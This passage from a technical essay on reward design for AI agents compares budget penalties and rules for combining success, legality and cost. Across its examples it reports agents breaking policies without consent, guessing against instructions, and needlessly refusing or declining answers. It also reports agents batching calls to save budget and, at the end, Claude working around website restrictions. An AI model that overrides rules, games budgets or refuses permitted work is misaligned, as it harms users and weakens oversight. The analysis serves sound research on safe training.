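Suppose that the benefit of further reasoning shrinks exponentially, by a factor of e every s tokens. The preferred length ℓ* then grows in a straight line with effort:

ℓ*(b₂) − ℓ*(b₁) ≈ (s/τ)(b₂ − b₁).

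Moving from level 50 to 60 should therefore add about as many tokens as moving from 80 to 90. This is an approximation, and it no longer holds once the penalty reaches C_max, because further tokens don't increase it.

Raising the effort level from 25 to 100 increased success from 66.0% to 74.2% on DeepSWE, a software benchmark, and from 82.4% to 90.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. It also increased output tokens roughly 2.5-fold. Levels between 60 and 80 achieved most of the accuracy of level 100 with less than half its tokens. The final step to 100 made agent runs 1.6 to 1.8 times longer for little gain. When DeepSeek ran the model in three scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools), higher effort always made runs longer, but success improved unevenly, with plateaus and dips.

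Some developers train a separate specialist for each effort level and then train one model to imitate them all. Raschka reports that DeepSeek did this for the earlier V4, with a different length penalty for each specialist. According to Lamb and colleagues, the developers of the open model in *Kimi K3* (2026) also trained separate specialists, but with a step penalty. Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, was trained more like V4.1 Flash. Raschka reports that its developers varied the penalty per token with the requested effort, but they did not publish the formula.

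### Which penalty works best

Lamb and colleagues compared ten budget-dependent rewards in the same training set-up. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, where an agent does everyday digital tasks by writing Python code that calls simulated apps, and on BabyAI, a grid world described in text. Each agent learned to manage one resource (steps, tool calls or tokens on AppWorld, and turns on BabyAI). They grouped runs in sets of eight with the same task and budget, and used a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation.

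They measured *success within budget*, the share of runs that completed the task before the budget ran out. They also measured *compliance*, the share of runs that finished within budget when nothing forced them to stop, whether or not they succeeded.

Budget messages alone were not enough to keep agents within budget. With a budget of 36 steps, the untrained 9B and 4B models completed only 37% and 19% of AppWorld tasks within budget, respectively. Training on success alone improved the results, but the agent still complied poorly with the budget, even though it received the same messages as the other agents.

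Lamb and colleagues compared the rewards by their *mean regret*. A reward's regret is the gap, in percentage points, between its success within budget and the best reward's. They averaged this gap over all the budgets and then over the eight combinations of model, environment and resource.

| Name | Reward | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Dual | Success minus a linear penalty above the budget and an adjustable step | 2.92 |
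| Gate | 1 for success within budget, otherwise 0 | 3.33 |
| Linear-Cost | Success minus a linear penalty from the first unit | 3.75 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | Success minus a smooth penalty that starts at the budget and levels off at 1 | 3.82 |
| Sigmoid | Success minus a sigmoid penalty | 4.31 |
| Exp-Mag | Success, shrinking exponentially above the budget | 4.32 |
| Gate-Neg | Like Gate, but −1 for any run over budget | 6.00 |
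| Rate | Success minus an adjustable step | 7.46 |
| Trunc | The run stops at the budget and earns 1 if it has succeeded by then | 7.56 |
| Linear-Mag | Success minus a linear penalty above the budget | 14.01 |

Most of these figures come from a single training run per setting. When Lamb and colleagues repeated one setting with two more random seeds, the results differed by about ten points for Linear-Mag at intermediate budgets and by a few points for Sigmoid-Gate. The order of the top few rewards could therefore easily change. Sigmoid-Gate, for instance, ranks only fourth by mean regret, but it was the best reward at individual budgets more often than any other (20.1% of the time). Linear-Mag's deficit is more certain because, except at the loosest budgets, it generally trailed Sigmoid-Gate with every seed.

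Trunc and Gate give almost the same scores, and a run that needs more than its budget normally earns nothing under either. Trunc ends the record at the limit, while Gate lets the run continue. Under Gate, if another run in the group succeeded within budget, every token of the over-budget run gets a negative advantage, including those written after the limit. Lamb and colleagues attribute Gate's lead of about four points to this signal. Nothing an agent does after its budget runs out can affect whether it succeeds within budget, so the signal presumably helps by discouraging habits that also waste steps earlier, such as repeated checking. Trunc does make training faster, because the agent never generates the extra steps.

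Letting runs continue also helps under the softer penalties. If no run in a group succeeds within budget, one that succeeds slightly over budget can still score higher than the failures, so the agent can learn from it how to do the task. This benefit is lost under Gate, which scores both the over-budget success and the failures at 0.

Gate-Neg generally complied most but succeeded less often than Gate. Suppose an agent has just enough budget for one more attempt, which will either complete the task in time, with probability p, or run over. Stopping now earns 0. Under Gate the attempt earns p on average, so it is always worth making. Under Gate-Neg it earns

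p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

which is positive only if p is more than one half. The agent should therefore abandon an attempt with a 40% chance of success. Lamb and colleagues likewise suggest that the penalty makes agents hesitant near the limit. No reward produced perfect compliance, so a strict limit still requires software that cuts the agent off. Once that is in place, there is little reason to accept Gate-Neg's lost successes.

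Dual combines two penalties of at most 0.5 each: Linear-Mag's penalty and a step, which deducts the same amount however far a run overspends. Training raises the step's size while more than 5% of runs at a given budget overspend and lowers it when fewer do. Early in training, all eight runs in a group may fail and overspend. The step's deduction is then the same for all of them, so subtracting the group mean cancels it. The linear penalty still ranks a run that is 10% over budget above one that is 80% over, so the agent can learn from the group. Once some runs comply, the step clearly separates them from runs that narrowly overspend, which the linear penalty does not.

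The linear part hardly distinguishes those cases, which may be why Linear-Mag did so badly alone. A success 10% over budget still scores 0.95, far more than a failure within budget. Linear-Cost applies the same penalty per unit but starts from the first unit, and its regret was 10 points lower. It seems to have kept more runs within budget by encouraging savings throughout. Penalizing use within the budget is not essential, though, since Gate and Dual don't do so and performed at least as well.

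When agents trained with Gate or Gate-Neg exceeded their budgets, they generally did so by comparatively little, even though a step penalty does not increase with further calls after the limit. A penalty that grows with the overrun is evidently not necessary to keep overruns small.

The agents also adapted to AppWorld budgets not seen in training, to harder AppWorld tasks with unfamiliar apps and, without retraining, to a separate personal-assistant benchmark called ASTRA. But the experiments cover only two sizes of one model family in simulated environments. Agents that spent more also solved more tasks, generally, when Lamb and colleagues counted every success, including those over budget.

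### Saving only what is charged

Penalizing the use of one resource can leave another uncontrolled. On AppWorld, a step is one block of code, which can contain any number of calls, so an agent can save steps by putting several calls in one block. The 9B agent trained on success alone made about one call per step. Agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate and Dual made about 1.9 calls per step on a budget of 10 steps, and 1.5 to 1.6 on a budget of 32. At 1.9 calls per step, a 10-step budget allows about 19 calls, so an operator who pays by the call could not rely on it to limit calls to 10.

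The instructions told all the agents, including the one trained on success alone, to batch calls that did not depend on each other. The budget-based rewards gave agents a reason to follow this instruction. Lamb and colleagues did not test the rewards without the instruction, so the experiment cannot show how much batching the agents would have discovered on their own.

Batching saves nothing when the budget is measured in tool calls. With that kind of budget, the number of calls the agents made depended mostly on the difficulty of the task and changed little with the stated allowance, perhaps because most tasks need a certain number of calls. Neither kind of budget counted reasoning tokens. Lamb and colleagues leave budgets that cover several resources to future work, so a developer who cares about calls, tokens and delay would have to count each of them or convert them into money.

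Batching also makes the agent act on less information. In BabyAI one turn can contain many moves, but the agent sees nothing new until the block has finished, and one unrecognised move cancels the block and still uses up the turn. With a limit of seven turns, one agent sent the seven moves it needed to reach a door as a single block and completed its task in four turns. A wrong move in a grid world does little harm, but in the refund task a penalty per turn would give the agent a reason to put the approval request and the payment in the same block, and the money would go out before the supervisor had answered.

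## Combining the three scores into one

After the critic scores a run on success, legality and cost, a rule combines the three scores into one. The rule determines which faults a run can offset with better scores elsewhere.

For the refund, let S be 1 if the customer got the money and L be 1 if the agent kept to the rules, with each 0 otherwise. The scores are easier to combine if higher is better for all three, so let the cost score be E = 1 − N/40, where N is the number of calls in a run, assuming no run makes more than 40. E is 0.70 for run A, 0.90 for B, 0.95 for C and 0.25 for D. The weights in the table are invented.

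| Rule | Formula | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.5S + 0.3L + 0.2E | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| Gate | L × (0.8S + 0.2E) | 0.94 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.85 |
| Product | S × L × E | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Conditions | 0.3L + 0.5LS + 0.2LSE | 0.94 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Strict priority | 4L + 2S + E | 6.70 | 2.90 | 4.95 | 6.25 |

All five rules put A first and D second. They disagree about B, the unauthorised payment, and C, the harmless refusal.

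### What each rule permits

A **weighted sum** lets a run make up for any fault with enough merit elsewhere. The weights determine the *exchange rates*, or how much of one term makes up for a loss in another. Here each call lowers the score by 0.005 and a violation lowers it by 0.3, as much as 60 calls. No run can save that many calls, but completing the task adds 0.5, which outweighs the violation and puts B above C. With weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, B would also score above D (0.86 against 0.70). A sum suits faults that the developer is willing to trade for gains elsewhere, such as a few extra calls for a better answer.

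A **gate** multiplies a score by 0 when a condition fails and by 1 otherwise. B drops to 0, and no cost saving can raise it. But every illegal run now gets the same 0, whether the agent skipped a confirmation or wiped a disk, so the agent learns nothing from a group in which all the runs broke a rule. C still gets 0.19 for its low cost, and an agent that ignored the customer altogether would get 0.20.

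If the reward is the **product** of all three scores, a zero on any of them makes the whole reward zero. B and C tie at 0, and in a GRPO group of these four runs both would get an advantage of −0.83, so training would discourage the refusal as strongly as the unauthorised payment. A product works better when the scores allow partial credit or when doing well on one is useless without the others. For example, the original leaderboard for the driving simulator CARLA takes the share of the route completed and multiplies it by a factor below 1 for each infraction.

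**Conditions** make one term count only if another is satisfied. If savings count only for runs that succeed legally, C falls to 0.30 and B to 0.50, so giving up quickly earns nothing extra, but B still wins because it succeeds. The formula in the table also counts success only in legal runs, which lowers B to 0. Experiments on GDPO, a training method discussed below, included a reward with this kind of condition.

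**Strict priority** compares two runs on legality first, on success only if they tie, and on cost only if they tie again. The formula does this by making each weight larger than the most the lower terms can add up to. This works only if legality and success are pass/fail. If a judge graded legality from 0 to 1, a run with 0.98 would have to beat a run with 0.97 regardless of success or cost, and noise in the judge's grades would decide most comparisons. The developer would first have to choose a pass mark to convert the grades to pass/fail.

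On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct that sets boundaries for its in-house models (Gibson, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, 2026). The 37-page document is intended to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. That ranking puts C above B, which rules out both the product and the weighted sum with the weights above. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there is no evidence about how well a reward built on it would work.

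Missed violations can still undo that order. Suppose the agent has no legal way to pay, so it must either decline like C or pay like B, and the checker catches a share q of such payments. Under the gate, a missed violation scores 0.98, as if it were legal. Paying scores 0.98(1 − q) on average and declining scores 0.19, so declining scores higher only if the checker catches more than 81% of violations. The threshold is 69% with conditions and 49% with the strict-priority formula. With the product, the checker must catch every violation. The stronger judge in Im's tests caught 45% of forbidden changes, too few for any of these rules.

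Raising the weight on legality from 4 to 10 in the strict-priority formula doesn't change the order of the runs in the table, but it lowers the required catch rate from 49% to 20%.

### DynaGraph: a cost penalty outside the gate

DynaGraph answers hard questions by splitting them into sub-tasks. A planner draws a graph whose nodes are the sub-tasks and assigns each to one of three specialists, for retrieving facts, logical deduction or writing. If a step goes wrong, the planner can insert a patch or rebuild part of the graph. Guo and colleagues train the planner with a critic that scores a run τ as

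R(τ) = L(τ) · Φ(τ) − λ · log(1 + n + γη).

L, the legality gate, checks only whether the plan is well formed. It is 0 if any node has a circular dependency or went to the wrong specialist. Φ is the task score, which a stronger "teacher" model assigns by comparing the answer with the correct one or, for open-ended questions, by checking what share of the answer's statements the evidence supports. The cost term counts the nodes n and the reconstructions η. γ sets how many nodes each reconstruction counts as, and λ scales the whole penalty. The critic scores several runs of each question, and DPO trains the planner on the resulting pairs.

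The gate multiplies only the task score. An illegal run therefore loses its credit for the answer but still benefits from being short. Take λ = 0.1, γ = 1 and the natural logarithm. A one-node plan that sends its only sub-task to the wrong specialist scores

0 − 0.1 · log(2) = −0.07.

A legal plan with 12 nodes and 3 reconstructions that gets the answer wrong scores

0 − 0.1 · log(16) = −0.28.

The illegal plan scores 0.21 higher than the legal one. If that difference is large enough to form a preference pair, DPO trains the planner to prefer the illegal plan. The legal plan would still lose if its answer were partly supported and earned a task score of 0.2. If it had succeeded, it would have scored 0.72 and won easily, so the fault affects only comparisons with legal runs that failed or nearly failed, which are common early in training and on hard questions.

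The same formula, applied to the refund with calls in place of nodes, gives B a score of −0.16 and C a score of −0.11. If the agent had made ten calls looking for a legal solution before it declined, it would have scored −0.24, below the agent that took the money.

How often DynaGraph's planner trains on such pairs depends on λ and γ, and Guo and colleagues publish no value for either. Their system performs well. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it answered 82.7% of the questions in MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 89.2% for a model nine times the size. They tested the system without patches and without reconstructions, but never with a different critic, so we can't tell from these results how much the reward contributed.

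The repair is to give illegal runs a fixed score below anything that a legal run can get:

- R(τ) = Φ(τ) − K(τ) if the run is legal
- R(τ) = −K_max − m if it is not

K is the cost penalty, K_max is its largest possible value, and m is a positive margin. Guo and colleagues already limit the number of reconstructions, so adding a limit on nodes makes K_max finite. With at most 30 nodes and 5 reconstructions, K_max is 0.1 · log(36) = 0.36, and a floor of −0.5 would be low enough. The margin m should be at least as large as the margin for forming pairs. Otherwise the critic would discard some of the pairs that compare an illegal plan with a poor legal one. A developer who also wants to order the illegal runs can subtract more for severe violations, since that only lowers their scores further.

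### The lunar robot: penalties inside the gate

Moving the cost penalty inside the gate, so that an illegal run scores 0 in total, makes the problem worse. In the example above, the illegal plan would rise from −0.07 to 0 while the failed legal plan stayed at −0.28.

In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) examine this fault in a simulated four-legged robot with an arm. The robot has to move its hand to a target position on rough ground under lunar gravity while respecting limits such as those on joint speed, torque and foot impact. A method called Constraints as Terminations enforces the limits by multiplying the reward at each step by 1 − δ, where δ grows with the worst violation. δ can reach 0.25 for soft limits, such as walking speed, and is 1 for hard limits, such as falling over. The factor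 also applies to the rewards at all later steps, as if the run had ended with probability δ.

Robot training usually includes penalties for wasted power and jerky movement. Write r for the task reward at a step and p for the penalties. The robot then receives

(1 − δ)(r − p) = (1 − δ)r − (1 − δ)p,

so a violation reduces the penalties by the same factor as the reward. With r = 0.4 and p = 1.0, a legal step scores −0.6, a step that breaks a soft limit as badly as possible scores −0.45, and a step that breaks a hard limit scores 0. The most serious violation gets the best score. If r were larger than p, a violation would still lower the total, though by less than the designer intended.

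Power use and violations also tend to occur together, because the fast, forceful movements that use the most power are the ones that exceed the speed and torque limits. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues point out that the robot then gets both the benefit of breaking the limit and a smaller penalty for the power it uses.

They make every term zero or positive. For power use ψ, they add a reward of exp(−ψ/μ) instead of subtracting a penalty. This reward is 1 when the robot uses no power and shrinks towards 0 as it uses more, at a rate set by μ. Multiplying a positive number by a factor below 1 can only reduce it, so a violation can no longer raise the total. The gate in the first table is safe for the same reason. If it had been L × (S − N/40), B would have scored 0, which is higher than C's −0.05.

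In simulation, the trained robot broke no hard limits and spent as little as a tenth of the time beyond its soft limits that a robot trained without limits did. This comparison measures the effect of the constraints as a whole, so the argument for positive terms is algebraic rather than experimental. If an agent decides when to stop, positive rewards at every step would also encourage long runs, as summing step scores does. Giving the whole run a single score avoids this.

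### ToolRLA: a sum with one very large penalty

ToolRLA's assistant looks up portfolios and market data for financial advisers, who must not promise returns or recommend individual stocks. Liu adds four terms.

| Term | Values | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0 or 1 | Whether the output is valid and names its tools correctly |
| Correctness | 0 to 1 | Tool names × required tools called × accuracy of the parameters |
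| Efficiency | 0 to 1 | 1 minus the excess steps, as a share of an expert-annotated best run |
| Compliance | −10 or 0 | Whether the checker found a regulatory violation |

Suppose that refund run A is the annotated best run, that the task requires an order look-up, an approval request and a payment, and that efficiency cannot exceed 1. A scores 3 and B scores −7.33, so the penalty works as intended. But C, in which the agent declined after one successful look-up, scores 2.33, while D, in which the agent paid the refund legally in 30 calls, scores only 2. The sum ranks the quick failure higher because C gets full marks for efficiency and D gets none. Multiplying efficiency by correctness would fix this by lowering C to 1.67 and leaving D at 2.

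No term in the reward checks the final answer directly. Liu examined 200 of the trained assistant's failures and found that 42 were incomplete final answers and 78, the largest group, were wrong parameter values.

The product inside the correctness term is the best-tested part of the design. If the assistant calls a tool that doesn't exist, correctness is 0 however accurate the parameters are, whereas a plain average would still award two thirds of the credit for getting the other two factors right. Liu trained both versions and tested them on 500 real queries:

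| Reward | Tool errors | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 21% | 82% |
| Four terms, correctness as a sum | 22% | 80% |
| Four terms, correctness as a product | 15% | 88% |

When correctness was a sum, the detailed reward did no better than a pass/fail reward, so nearly all of its advantage came from how Liu combined the scores. The gap is too large to be explained by which 500 queries were chosen, but Liu reports only one result per reward, so chance variation in training could explain part of it.

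The evidence for the compliance penalty is weaker. The other terms add up to at most 3, so a perfect answer with a violation scores −7 under a penalty of 10 and −2 under a penalty of 5. Both scores are below every compliant answer's. Yet Liu reports that 5 "proved insufficient" and that 20 brought no further gain, without giving figures for either.

A penalty that ranks single runs correctly may still be too small, because an imperfect checker applies it only some of the time. Suppose answering freely scores 3 but the checker flags a fifth of such answers, while answering cautiously always scores 1.5. Answering freely then averages 2 with a penalty of 5 and 1 with a penalty of 10, so cautious answers score higher on average only with the larger penalty, although both penalties rank every flagged answer last. This would fit Liu's report, but without the figures it is a guess. GRPO also weakens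 large penalties, because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which grows with the penalty. In Liu's groups of eight, a lone violating run's advantage can't fall below −2.65, however large P is.

The checker searches for forbidden phrases and then runs a small trained classifier, but it missed violations. In one case, an adviser asked whether a client had made any large recent withdrawals. The assistant correctly reported one of $500,000, then added that the client might be losing confidence in the market and suggested monitoring her emotional state. The answer passed because it didn't promise returns or recommend a stock. It still broke the rules, because nothing in the account supported the remark about her confidence and the suggestion encouraged the adviser to exploit her mood.

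Liu dealt with such cases in a further training stage. Compliance officers compared answers to sensitive questions, and Liu used DPO to train the assistant on 2,038 of their preferences. The officers agreed on only 84% of the comparisons, and a colleague settled the rest. At first the assistant refused 8% of requests unnecessarily. Liu cut this to 1.5% by adding about 300 pairs that favored helpful answers over overcautious ones and by keeping the assistant closer to the earlier model. After this stage, the assistant answered the question about withdrawals with only the amount.

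Violations fell from 12% with the company's old system to 0.8% at the end. About half of that fall seems to have come from the preference stage:

| System | Violations |
|---|---|
| Old system | 12.0% |
| After imitating good examples | 10.5% |
| Then GRPO with a pass/fail reward | 6.5% |
| Or GRPO with four terms, correctness as a sum | 6.2% |
| Complete ToolRLA, with the preference stage | 0.8% |

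The split is approximate because Liu gives no rate for the product version before the preference stage. If that version was no more compliant than the sum version, GRPO and the earlier steps removed 5.8 percentage points and the officers' preferences removed 5.4. The penalty of 10 may have contributed little, since the reward that included it ended only 0.3 points below pass/fail, a difference of one or two queries. Liu states that violations rose when he removed the compliance term, but doesn't say by how much.

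### Safety gates in automated driving

Planners for automated cars use composite scores that multiply a weighted sum by safety gates. *Plan-R1* (Tang, Kan and colleagues, 2025) trains a planner with such a score on nuPlan, a benchmark that simulates traffic from recorded drives. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) uses one on the same benchmark to choose between the plans of two existing planners several times a second, without training either.

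| | Plan-R1 | Mosaic |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the score | Training | Choosing between plans |
| Gates | Collision, leaving the road | Collision, leaving the road, wrong direction, standing still |
| Kind of gate | 0 or 1 | Mostly graded from 0 to 1 |
| Weight of time to collision | 5 | 7 |
| Weight of progress | 1 | 5 |
| Weight of comfort | 2 | 2 |
| Weight of keeping to the speed limit | 2 | none |

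A gate does not reward a car for moving. In Plan-R1's score, a car that stands still out of everyone's way can earn 9 of the 10 points, losing only the one for progress. When Tang and colleagues removed the progress term, the car's progress score fell from 92 to 69 out of 100, and its overall benchmark score fell from 91 to 80. Removing the comfort or speed term, which each have twice the weight of progress, lowered the overall score by about one point. Only removing the collision gate lowered it more, to 73. Mosaic discourages standing still with a gate that scales down the score of any plan that covers less than a fifth of the expected distance.

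The collision gate also did not guarantee safer driving. Standard GRPO raised Plan-R1's overall score from 85.6 to 88.7 but lowered its collision score, where higher is safer, from 94.8 to 93.9. Tang and colleagues attribute this drop to the division by each group's standard deviation. Nearly 80% of the groups contained no safety violation, and their runs differed only in things like comfort. The division magnified those small differences so that they counted as much as a crash in another group. When they divided every group by the same constant instead, the collision score rose to 97.3 with the reward unchanged.

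Mosaic's graded gates let a plan make up for a small collision with a higher weighted average, which Plan-R1's gates don't allow. The collision factor is 1 minus the largest share of the car that overlaps another road user in the simulated plan, so a plan with a 5% overlap keeps 95% of its score. If its weighted average is 0.90, it scores 0.86, higher than a collision-free plan with an average of 0.80. For a parked car or other fixed obstacle, the factor never falls below 0.5.

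Mosaic relies on a separate pass/fail check to prevent this. Before scoring, the system rejects every plan that would cause a collision within two seconds, and if neither plan survives, the car brakes hard. In 1,118 test scenarios, the car caused 40 collisions without this check and 16 with it. Le Large and colleagues judge that no planner could have avoided ten of those 16, because of faults in the benchmark such as scenarios that begin with a crash under way. The two planners caused 15 and 17 collisions when each drove alone with the check, so choosing between them did little to prevent collisions. It did improve the overall score, from 93.4 for the better planner to 94.2. Halving or doubling the weights for progress and time to collision changed that score by at most 0.33 points, because the system had only two plans to choose from and they scored equally in more than half of all steps.

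A developer could select among finished refund runs in the same way, by discarding B, choosing A over D because it scores higher, and falling back on declining if no legal attempt succeeded. In training, however, B has to stay in the group with a score below every legal run, because otherwise the agent would never get a negative advantage for the unauthorised payment.

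## How accuracy, legality and cost trade off in practice

Any way of combining the three scores determines how much each fault counts, for example how many completed refunds offset one unauthorised payment. This matters only if the developer has to trade one score against another. If one agent completes more refunds than the others, breaks fewer rules and costs less, it will rank first under any sensible weights. It therefore makes sense to measure what the available agents can do before setting the weights.

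### Plotting the Pareto front

One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of policies that no other available policy dominates. A policy on the front can improve on one objective only by doing worse on another, as Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*.

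To plot a front, the developer needs a varied set of policies, which could be different models, one model at several effort levels, versions saved during training, or agents trained with very different reward weights. Each policy attempts the same tasks several times, and the critic records success, violations and cost separately. The developer then removes every dominated policy and plots the rest. A chart usually shows only two terms at a time, but the dominance test has to use all three, because an agent that does poorly on success and cost may be the only one that follows the rules.

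The points on the chart are estimates. An agent with no violations in 100 runs could still have a true violation rate of up to about 3%. The developer needs roughly 2,000 independent runs of each agent to tell a 57% success rate from a 60% one. With far fewer runs, some agents will be on the front by luck.

### What a weighted sum cannot select

Suppose the developer has three policies for the refund task. P completes 90% of requests but breaks a rule in 20% of its runs. Q completes 50% and never breaks a rule. M completes 57% and breaks a rule in 5% of its runs. None dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. The table shows each policy's score, which is its success rate minus w times its violation rate, where w is the weight on violations. The last row is explained below.

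| Policy | Success | Violations | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Q | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| M | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| P for a quarter of requests, Q for the rest | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

No value of w makes M the best. M beats Q only if

0.57 − 0.05w > 0.50, so w < 1.4,

and it beats P only if

0.57 − 0.05w > 0.90 − 0.20w, so w > 2.2.

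Lu and colleagues explain this geometrically. The weights fix the slope of a straight line, and maximising the weighted sum means sliding that line in from the good corner of the chart until it touches a point. Here the front is non-convex, meaning it has a dent. M lies in the dent between P and Q, so the line always reaches P or Q first.

The chart also shows that changing w matters only when it crosses 2, since every w below 2 selects P and every w above 2 selects Q. Raising w from 0.5 to 1.9 changes nothing, but raising it from 1.9 to 2.1 cuts violations from one in five runs to none and the share of requests completed from 90% to 50%.

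A good defense of weighted sums is that nobody needs M. The developer can send each request to P with probability p and to Q otherwise. On average, this succeeds in 0.5 + 0.4p of runs and breaks a rule in 0.2p of them. With p = 0.25, the mixture breaks rules as often as M but completes 60% of requests instead of 57%. With p = 0.20, it does better than M on both measures, completing 58% of requests and breaking rules in 4%. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) uses the same argument for accuracy and cost, since a user who picks between two agents at random can reach any point on the straight line that joins them.

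This works well for cost, because the operator pays the total bill and a cheap run offsets an expensive one. Violations can't be offset this way, because legal runs do nothing for the people a violation affects. In 1,000 requests, the mixture sends 750 to Q but still produces about 50 violations, all from an agent that the operator already knew to break the rules in one run out of five.

This objection is a weak defense of M, because M also produces 50 violations in 1,000 requests. An operator who can't accept any violations should use Q, which a weighted sum can select. M is the right choice when the requirement applies to each agent rather than to the average across agents. For example, if the shop bars any agent with a violation rate above 10% from handling payments, it can't use P or the mixture, and M is the best remaining option. M could also be better if its violations were mostly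 skipped confirmations and P's were mostly unauthorised payments, since a violation rate counts both the same. If the operator can tell in advance which requests P handles safely, sending P those requests will work better than assigning requests at random.

Lu and colleagues argue that the dent matters especially in reinforcement learning, because a model's scores depend so irregularly on its parameters. In principle, though, a language model can mix P and Q itself. It samples its words at random, so its first few words could determine whether it behaves like P or like Q for the rest of the run. But it is hard to train the model to mix them in the right proportions. At w = 2, P, Q and every mixture of the two have the same score, so the reward doesn't favour a quarter over any other proportion. At any other weight, training pushes the agent towards pure P or pure Q.

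A developer who wants a violation rate of 5% is therefore better off setting that rate as a constraint. In *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri (2025) trains language models this way, maximising one objective while keeping the others above set thresholds.

### Accuracy against cost

The largest public set of cost measurements comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs agents on many benchmarks with the same software and records the cost of each run. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000 in total.

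More expensive models were often no more accurate. The most expensive model was on the Pareto front of accuracy and cost in only one of the nine benchmarks. On average, fewer than a third of the models tested on a benchmark were on its front, so most had an alternative that was at least as accurate and no more expensive. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest models, was on the front most often, in seven benchmarks.

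Large differences in cost can come with small differences in accuracy. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, two combinations of model and scaffold differed by two percentage points in accuracy, but one cost $171 and the other $1,577. On ScienceAgentBench, GPT-5 scored 30% and o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. Someone might at least accept the second trade-off, if three more correct analyses in a hundred are worth five times the price.

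Kapoor and colleagues also compared models at low and high reasoning effort. In 21 of 36 comparisons, more effort gave equal or lower accuracy.

That result may not hold for newer models, since all the models tested date from 2025 or earlier. For Anthropic's models, the "high" setting also meant only 4,096 reasoning tokens. Higher spending generally raised success for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and for the agents that Lamb and colleagues trained. Even in HAL, accuracy rose with token use on six of the nine benchmarks. Extra computation can improve accuracy, but a higher price or a higher reasoning setting doesn't guarantee it.

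A Pareto front drawn in dollars also shifts when token prices change, even if the agents stay the same. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the front for accuracy and tokens in three of the eight benchmarks it ran on, but on the front for accuracy and dollars in only one, because its tokens were expensive. The price of o3 fell by 80% after its release. A developer who plots dollars should keep the token counts to redraw the chart when prices change.

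A reanalysis of HAL's data suggests that even these fronts are less certain than they look. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan, 2026) used 58,197 single-task records from seven benchmarks to examine each step along the fronts from one agent to the next more expensive one. In 27 of 35 steps, the data were insufficient to tell whether the difference in accuracy was real. The agents in those steps may still differ in accuracy, but a buyer who chooses the more expensive one pays a known extra cost for a gain that may not exist.

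The costs were also uncertain. Reported costs differed from standardised estimates based on token counts by a factor of up to 11.7. An error of that size is larger than the ninefold gap on Online Mind2Web and could make one of the cheapest agents look like one of the most expensive, or the reverse.

More testing would settle some of these comparisons, but testing agents is expensive. Srinivasan found that a simple method, successive halving, saves most of the money. The evaluator tries every agent on a few tasks, drops the weaker ones, and spends the rest of the budget on those that remain. On SWE-bench this reached the study's selection target for 6.6% of the cost of running every agent on every task, provided the evaluator knew each task's cost in advance. It was the cheapest method on six of the seven benchmarks and tied for cheapest on the other.

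### Accuracy against legality

HAL's main scores don't measure legality. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that fails and leaks the user's credit card details. When they searched the logs, they found agents booking flights with the wrong card.

*ST-WebAgentBench* (2024) pairs 375 office tasks on the web with 3,057 policy templates. Its main measure, CuP, counts a completed task only if the agent followed the policies that applied. The agents completed up to 34% of the tasks, but they followed the policies in fewer than two-thirds of those completions. In about 70% of the violations, the agent acted without the user's consent or did not stick to the task as given. The results come from three open agents that all ran on GPT-4o, so they are weak evidence about current models.

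Counting only legal completions has the same weakness as a gate, because an illegal success scores no worse than a harmless failure. P fails in 10% of its runs and breaks a rule in 20%, so at least half of its violations happen in successful runs. Its share of legal completions is between 70% and 80%, depending on how many of the other violations do too. M's share is between 52% and 57%, and Q's is 50%. The measure therefore ranks P first by a wide margin despite its violations. A developer who uses this measure also needs the violation rate. ST-WebAgentBench reports a risk ratio as well.

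When agents complete more tasks than they complete legally, some of their successes involved breaking rules. This doesn't prove that accuracy and legality conflict, because the agents might have succeeded just as often by following the rules. In Lichkovski and colleagues' EU law tests, models often acted unlawfully even though every request had a lawful solution, so the violations may not have added any successes.

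A test creates a real conflict between success and legality only if it removes the legal route, as Lee and colleagues did in their workplace scenarios. No single run could be both successful and legal, and pressure to finish made the agents more likely to commit violations. Training with a reward for completion and too small a penalty for violations would presumably have a similar effect, but the experiment changed the software around the models and did not retrain them.

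A milder conflict appears in HAL. The instructions for AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, forbid guessing. Some agents broke this rule and scored higher by guessing from common patterns than by doing the required search. Others applied the rule too strictly. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the right information but declined to answer because it wasn't sure the information was sufficient. This lowered its accuracy unnecessarily, since an answer backed by evidence would not have been a guess.

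Agents also choose completion over restraint outside of simulations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes what its Claude models did on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The cases fall into four groups:

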